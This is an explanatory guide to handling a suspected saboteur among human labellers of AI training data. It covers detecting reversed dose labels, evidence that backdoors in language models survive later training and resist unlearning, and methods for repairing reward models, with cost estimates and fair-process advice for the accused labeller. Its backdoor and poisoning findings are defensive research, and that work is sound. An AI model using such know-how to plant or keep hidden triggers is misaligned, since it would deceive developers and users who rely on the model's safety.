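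The sample may need to be large. Suppose the suspect is one of the ten dose labellers in the illustrative dataset, where honest specialists agree 86% of the time. In a sample of 50 dose comparisons, an honest labeller would match the new labels on about 43. A labeller who had reversed 20 of her 200 dose labels would match on about 39, which an honest labeller could easily score by chance. Relabelling all 200 would cost $500 and make the difference clearer, because an honest labeller would match on about 172 and one who had reversed 20 would match on about 158.

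The right remedy depends on how the labels have been used. If no model has been trained on them, the developer only has to replace them. If a deployed model gives unsafe advice, the developer should withdraw it immediately and investigate the cause afterwards, because users would remain at risk if it stayed in use during retraining. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer could stop the model from answering questions about doses until more is known.

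### Will later training remove the damage?

Developers often train a model further after it has learned from a set of labels, but this may not remove any damage the labels did. The best-known evidence for this is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), it found that backdoors for writing insecure code survived reinforcement learning intended to make models helpful, honest and harmless.

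Later results are mixed. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference data almost completely disabled a backdoor learned during supervised fine-tuning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes a similar test on GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model, which had learned a backdoor from 90 or 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000. Between 50 and 100 clean examples weakened the backdoor considerably but did not remove it.

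Zhan and colleagues tested three programming models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. At first, the backdoor worked in all 100 test cases. Fine-tuning on ordinary programming tasks reduced its success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Reinforcement learning on more programming tasks then left the rate almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a different test of the largest model, the success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, although a change of that size could be due to chance.

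The attacker in this experiment supplied the whole model and so had far more control than a labeller. Zhan and colleagues also found that weaker backdoors were less likely to survive fine-tuning, so a labeller's backdoor may be easier to remove. But the developer would still have to check that it was gone, and ordinary tests would not be enough, because the backdoor never activated in the 100 matching cases without the trigger.

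### Can a model unlearn the labels?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain examples, without retraining it from scratch. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. No method removed the effects of all the attacks.

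Overall accuracy is a poor test of whether a repair has worked. In one experiment, poisoning 750 of 50,000 images reduced a classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. Continuing to train it on the clean images raised this to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But the same method usually failed to remove attacks on specific images, even when overall accuracy looked normal.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones do, so a short repair may not move it all the way back. They also seem to move it in directions that clean examples hardly affect. The evidence for both explanations comes from much simpler models. These attacks altered the images or text, so they are only a rough guide to what happens when someone reverses labels.

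Unlearning has worked better in tests with false labels, at least on images. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks (2023)* reports that its method recovered much of a small classifier's lost accuracy, even when an attacker had reversed up to half of the labels. *MUBox (2025)* found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and the setting. One method it tested maintained accuracy with 2,500 false labels but not with 5,000.

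All these tests assume that the developer has found every bad example. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, examined what happens when the developer has found only some. They put a trigger in 500 images and mislabelled them. Retraining without the images already found didn't help at all until the developer had found at least 80% of the 500. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, also warn that any remaining poison can bring the backdoor back.

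Goel and colleagues also swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs, without changing the images. This is closer to what a labeller can do, and here retraining improved the model steadily as the developer found more of the false labels. Selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the parts of a model most closely linked to the bad examples, removed the backdoor when the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned images, but it did not help with the swapped labels. In one dataset, it also lowered accuracy on other images by about nine points.

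If each labeller has their own code, the developer can find all of one person's labels at once. The greater risk is missing an accomplice. If two people reversed the same number of labels to plant a backdoor and the developer caught only one of them, it would find only half of the false labels, which was too few for retraining to help in Goel and colleagues' backdoor test. The developer should therefore look for accomplices before paying for retraining.

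### Repairing a backdoor or a reward model

A backdoor is easier to remove once the developer knows its trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware (2025)* describes training a model to reveal its trigger. Unlearning then reduced the attack's success rate to between 0% and about 5% in five backdoored models. The developer could also use the trigger to block suspicious requests while preparing a repair. Such a filter was between 89% and 100% accurate on the same five models.

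*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack (2026)* also assumes that the developer knows the trigger. *BackFlush (2026)* claims to reduce an attack's success rate to about 1% without knowing the trigger, by adding extra data to the model and then removing it. None of these methods is designed for a labeller who simply made a model favour higher doses, because there would be no trigger to find.

Other researchers have tried to repair the reward model itself. *Preference Instability in Reward Models (2026)* used a reward model from Rando and Tramèr's work that had been trained on data with 10% of the examples poisoned. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into separate features, found those that became unusually active when the trigger was present, and suppressed them.

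They tested this repair on pairs of answers that the model ranked correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it. After the repair, the model ranked about 95% of the triggered pairs correctly. It also misranked about 4% to 6% of the same pairs without the trigger, all of which it had ranked correctly before.

A second method, which learned a correction to each score, was less reliable. It corrected 91.5% of the triggered pairs in a test of truthfulness but only 21.3% in a test of harmlessness. Both methods need examples with and without the trigger, so the developer has to know what the trigger is. The researchers also didn't train a chatbot with the repaired reward model. Correcting the reward model will not change what a chatbot writes if it has already learned from the faulty scores.

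### What each remedy would cost

Suppose the suspect in the illustrative dataset is a dose labeller who labelled 200 medical and 200 general comparisons. At three minutes per comparison, with specialists paid $50 an hour and everyone else $15, relabelling all 400 once would cost $650.

For the computing, suppose that the reward model and the main model each have 70 billion parameters and that each comparison contains 1,000 tokens. A GPU, the type of processor that developers use for training, costs $3 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for every token. Training the reward model once on all 100,000 comparisons would therefore take

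6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations,

which is about 29 hours on one GPU and costs about $90.

The main model costs more because reinforcement learning also involves generating and scoring answers. With five million answers of 1,000 tokens each, and 12 calculations per parameter per token, the computing would cost about $8,750. Suppose also that engineers at $100 an hour need 20 hours to test the new reward model and 300 to test the new main model.

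| Remedy | Staff | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel 400 items | $650 | None | $650 |
| Retrain and test the reward model | $2,000 | $90 | $2,090 |
| Retrain and test the main model | $30,000 | $8,750 | $38,750 |

Doing all three would cost $41,490. A leading commercial model would cost far more to retrain, but the three costs would probably still rank in the same order.

The developer should retrain the reward model first, since that is relatively cheap, and compare the old and new versions on trusted questions about doses. A clear difference would strengthen the case for retraining the main model. If there were a 10% chance that the false labels had changed the main model's advice, retraining it would be worthwhile only if the change would otherwise cause more than about $390,000 of damage.

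DPO has no reward model to check first. Computing would cost about $120, much less than for reinforcement learning, but the developer would still need to spend $30,000 on testing the main model.

### Treating the labeller fairly

The developer has to decide separately what to do about the labels and about the suspected labeller. Replacing 400 labels costs $650, so a reasonable suspicion is enough to justify it. Dismissal can take away someone's income and damage her reputation, so it needs much stronger evidence.

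A statistic alone should never lead to a penalty. In the earlier example of gold questions, dismissing everyone the test flagged would punish 13 honest people for each saboteur.

The developer should notify the labeller on the day it suspends her access. It should tell her which work is in question, what the concern is, who will decide and how long the decision will take. It should also tell her that the suspension is a precaution. The developer can keep its gold questions secret but has to show her enough of the disputed items for her to answer the concern.

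She should then have a chance to explain, with a colleague or union representative if she wants one. She may know of a confusing instruction or a software fault, have a good medical reason for her answers, or have had her account used by someone else. Someone other than the manager who raised the suspicion should make the decision, and the labeller should be able to appeal to a person who had no part in it.

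The developer should pay a suspected labeller for all the work it has accepted from her, even if it later removes her labels from the dataset. It should also pay her during the suspension. Five eight-hour days at $50 an hour would cost $2,000, about as much as retraining and testing the reward model. Without this pay, an honest labeller would bear the cost of the developer's mistake, and the developer would have less reason to finish the investigation quickly.

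The developer should conclude that a suspected labeller mislabelled on purpose only if it has evidence of intent as well as a pattern that appears again in new labels. If the evidence shows only poor work, she may need clearer instructions or different tasks. If it clears her, the developer should restore her access, correct her record and tell everyone who knew about the suspicion that she was cleared.

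Many labellers work for a supplier, which could close a labeller's account as soon as the developer complains. The developer should therefore write these protections into the supplier's contract before work begins.
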